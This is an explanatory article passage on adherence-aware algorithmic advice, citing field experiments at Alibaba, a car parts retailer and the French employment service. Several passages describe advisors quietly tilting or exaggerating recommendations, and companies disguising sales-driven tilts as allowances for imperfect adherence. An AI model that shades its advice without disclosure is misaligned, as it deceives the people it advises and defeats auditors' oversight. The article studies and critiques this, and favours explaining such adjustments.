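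The researchers tried a simple version of this with 69 participants, who made forecasts such as the number of applications to a city grant program. The participants saw two recommendations labeled as coming from different AI systems. In some rounds, without telling participants, the researchers adjusted one recommendation so that its error was equal and opposite to the other's. The average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When participants saw both recommendations, they also gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecasts, so the two errors didn't fully cancel. The researchers needed the correct answer to make the adjustment, and a real advisor wouldn't have it.

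### When some advice is easier to follow

In the model so far, the person is equally likely to follow any recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider people who follow advice more readily when it is close to what they already do. This version is closer to pandering, and the advisor may need to adjust the recommendation even when there is only one decision to make.

For a single decision, the advisor should pick the option with the highest value of

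(chance that she follows it) × (its value − the value of her habit).

In Che and colleagues' model, the department that panders multiplies an option's whole value by its chance of acceptance, because the department gets nothing if the dean chooses the alternative. Suppose a decision-maker's habit is worth 10, a bold option is worth 14 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, and a cautious option is worth 11 and has a 70% chance. The department would recommend the cautious option, since 70% of 11 is 7.7 and 50% of 14 is only 7. An advisor who also cares about the habit's value would recommend the bold option, because it improves on the habit by 2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the cautious one. He would switch to the cautious option only if its chance of acceptance were more than four times the bold option's.

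Researchers have begun to build such predictions into real decisions. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment for patients who also have HIV, warns that rules assuming perfect adherence may assign the wrong treatments. It instead uses each patient's predicted adherence to each treatment. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models the choice between a demanding addiction treatment and an easier, less effective one. If the easier treatment requires little enough of patients, the best policy is always to recommend it, even to patients who are likely to stick to the demanding one.

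An online service could skip this calculation and recommend whatever users are most likely to accept. Bied, Caillou and colleagues studied that shortcut in two field experiments with the French public employment service, reported in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026). An application shows that a job seeker thinks a vacancy is worth the effort, but not how much she stands to gain. She may be equally likely to apply for two vacancies even though one is three times as likely to lead to a job. In the paper's model, that vacancy is worth three times as much to her.

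Ranking vacancies by predicted applications was therefore not the best policy in theory, but it came close in practice. It did much better than ranking by either the job seeker's stated criteria or her chances of being hired. It worked well partly because job seekers considered their chances of being hired when deciding whether to apply. Someone choosing a medical treatment may not know enough to judge how likely each option is to work.

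### Evidence from shops and warehouses

People override algorithms often enough for this to matter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite merchants at a car parts retailer who overrode a decision tool 71% of the time. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.8%. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for growing ones, where the merchants may have had information that the tool lacked. The experiment didn't test adjusted recommendations.

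An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did test adjusted recommendations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouse workers who packed orders into boxes chosen by an algorithm. The workers deviated from the algorithm's recommendations for 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a larger box, which took extra time. The researchers trained a program to predict these switches and changed the recommendations for the packages where a switch was most likely. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment covered 782,360 packages and 757 workers over two weeks in 2018, according to an earlier abstract by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues.

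For the packages at risk, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, a relative drop of 19.3%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The drop in packing time is more important, because an advisor can always reduce overrides by recommending what people would do anyway, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet stress that adherence isn't their goal. It shows that the adjustment did some good. But workers had accepted the original box for about 70% of these packages, so any larger box the new algorithm recommended for those packages would have wasted cardboard.

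Sun and colleagues distinguish workers who deviate because they have a better solution from those who find the instructions too hard or tedious to carry out. An advisor should learn from the workers with better solutions and adjust its recommendations for the others. The two groups are easy to confuse because a record of overrides looks the same for both.

Studies in other fields also suggest that overriding a recommendation isn't always a mistake. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites one study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers access to an algorithm in a randomized trial with 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although the workers didn't follow the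 predictions mechanically. The researchers estimate that combining the workers' judgment with the algorithm would also do better than the algorithm alone.

### Changing something other than the recommendation

An advisor who expects a refusal can also say nothing. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a system that accounts for how often people follow advice and gives it only at critical moments. This may preserve people's patience for the advice that matters most, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that earlier research focused on when to abstain and neglected how abstaining affects people's response to later advice.

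Advisors can also keep the recommendation and change the argument for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice on dilemmas from AI advisors and preferred one that argued from the participants' values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favored. People may prefer an advisor without acting on its advice, but this result suggests that companies may not have to tilt recommendations to make them welcome.

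### How this differs from pandering

A pandering advisor tilts his recommendation to avoid a refusal that would hurt him, and the decision-maker would do better with an honest ranking. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the advisor tilts the recommendation only to help her. If the doctor's habit gave her patients 11.5 months instead of 10 and she followed advice half the time, the software should recommend the habit, her outside option, which a pandering advisor never recommends.

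In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the same formula steers people toward the advisor's target, whether that target is the truth or whatever an institution wants them to do. A company could therefore tilt its recommendations to raise sales and describe the tilt as an allowance for imperfect adherence. An auditor would need to know what the company was trying to maximize, because users' acceptance rate would look good whether or not that description was honest.

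In the pandering equilibrium, the decision-maker knows about the tilt and discounts the advice. The models in this section assume that people don't react to the tilt, which is a strong assumption if the same person gets advice every day. Suppose the homeowner realizes that the surveyor says $70,000 when he means $60,000. If she works back to $60,000 and still averages it with her own $50,000, she ends up at $55,000 again, and he would have to say $90,000 next time. The exaggeration could keep growing, as it does when an advisor in Crawford and Sobel's model tries to report an exact number.

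An advisor who shares the person's goals can easily avoid this problem by explaining the adjustment. The hospital software could show the doctor that the new drug is best if she will do the blood test, and that otherwise she should adjust the dose of the old one. She is the better judge of whether she will remember the test. If she commits to it, her patients get 14 months instead of 10.5. Without the explanation, she may conclude that the adjusted dose is the best treatment available.

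She would then have no reason to learn the follow-up, and the software would have little chance to detect whether she had. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat the habit and the adherence level as fixed. They acknowledge that trust may change with experience, but expect that a model in which advice and adherence affect each other would be intractable for complex decisions. They also point out that when a recommendation matches the habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed it.

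Never trying can mean missing a large benefit. Suppose that recommending the new drug for a year would teach the doctor to follow 90% of the software's advice. Her patients would average 9 months during that year instead of 10.5, but about 12.5 afterward. The later gains would make up for that year's losses in roughly nine months, though the patients treated during the training year would still be worse off.

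*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) partly accounts for such effects. In its model of therapy delivered through an app, the recommendation and the patient's decision whether to follow it both affect how engaged she is the next time, which in turn affects whether she follows the next recommendation. The app can also recommend nothing. An advisor using such a model can weigh whether a patient will follow today's advice against how that advice will affect her willingness to follow later recommendations.
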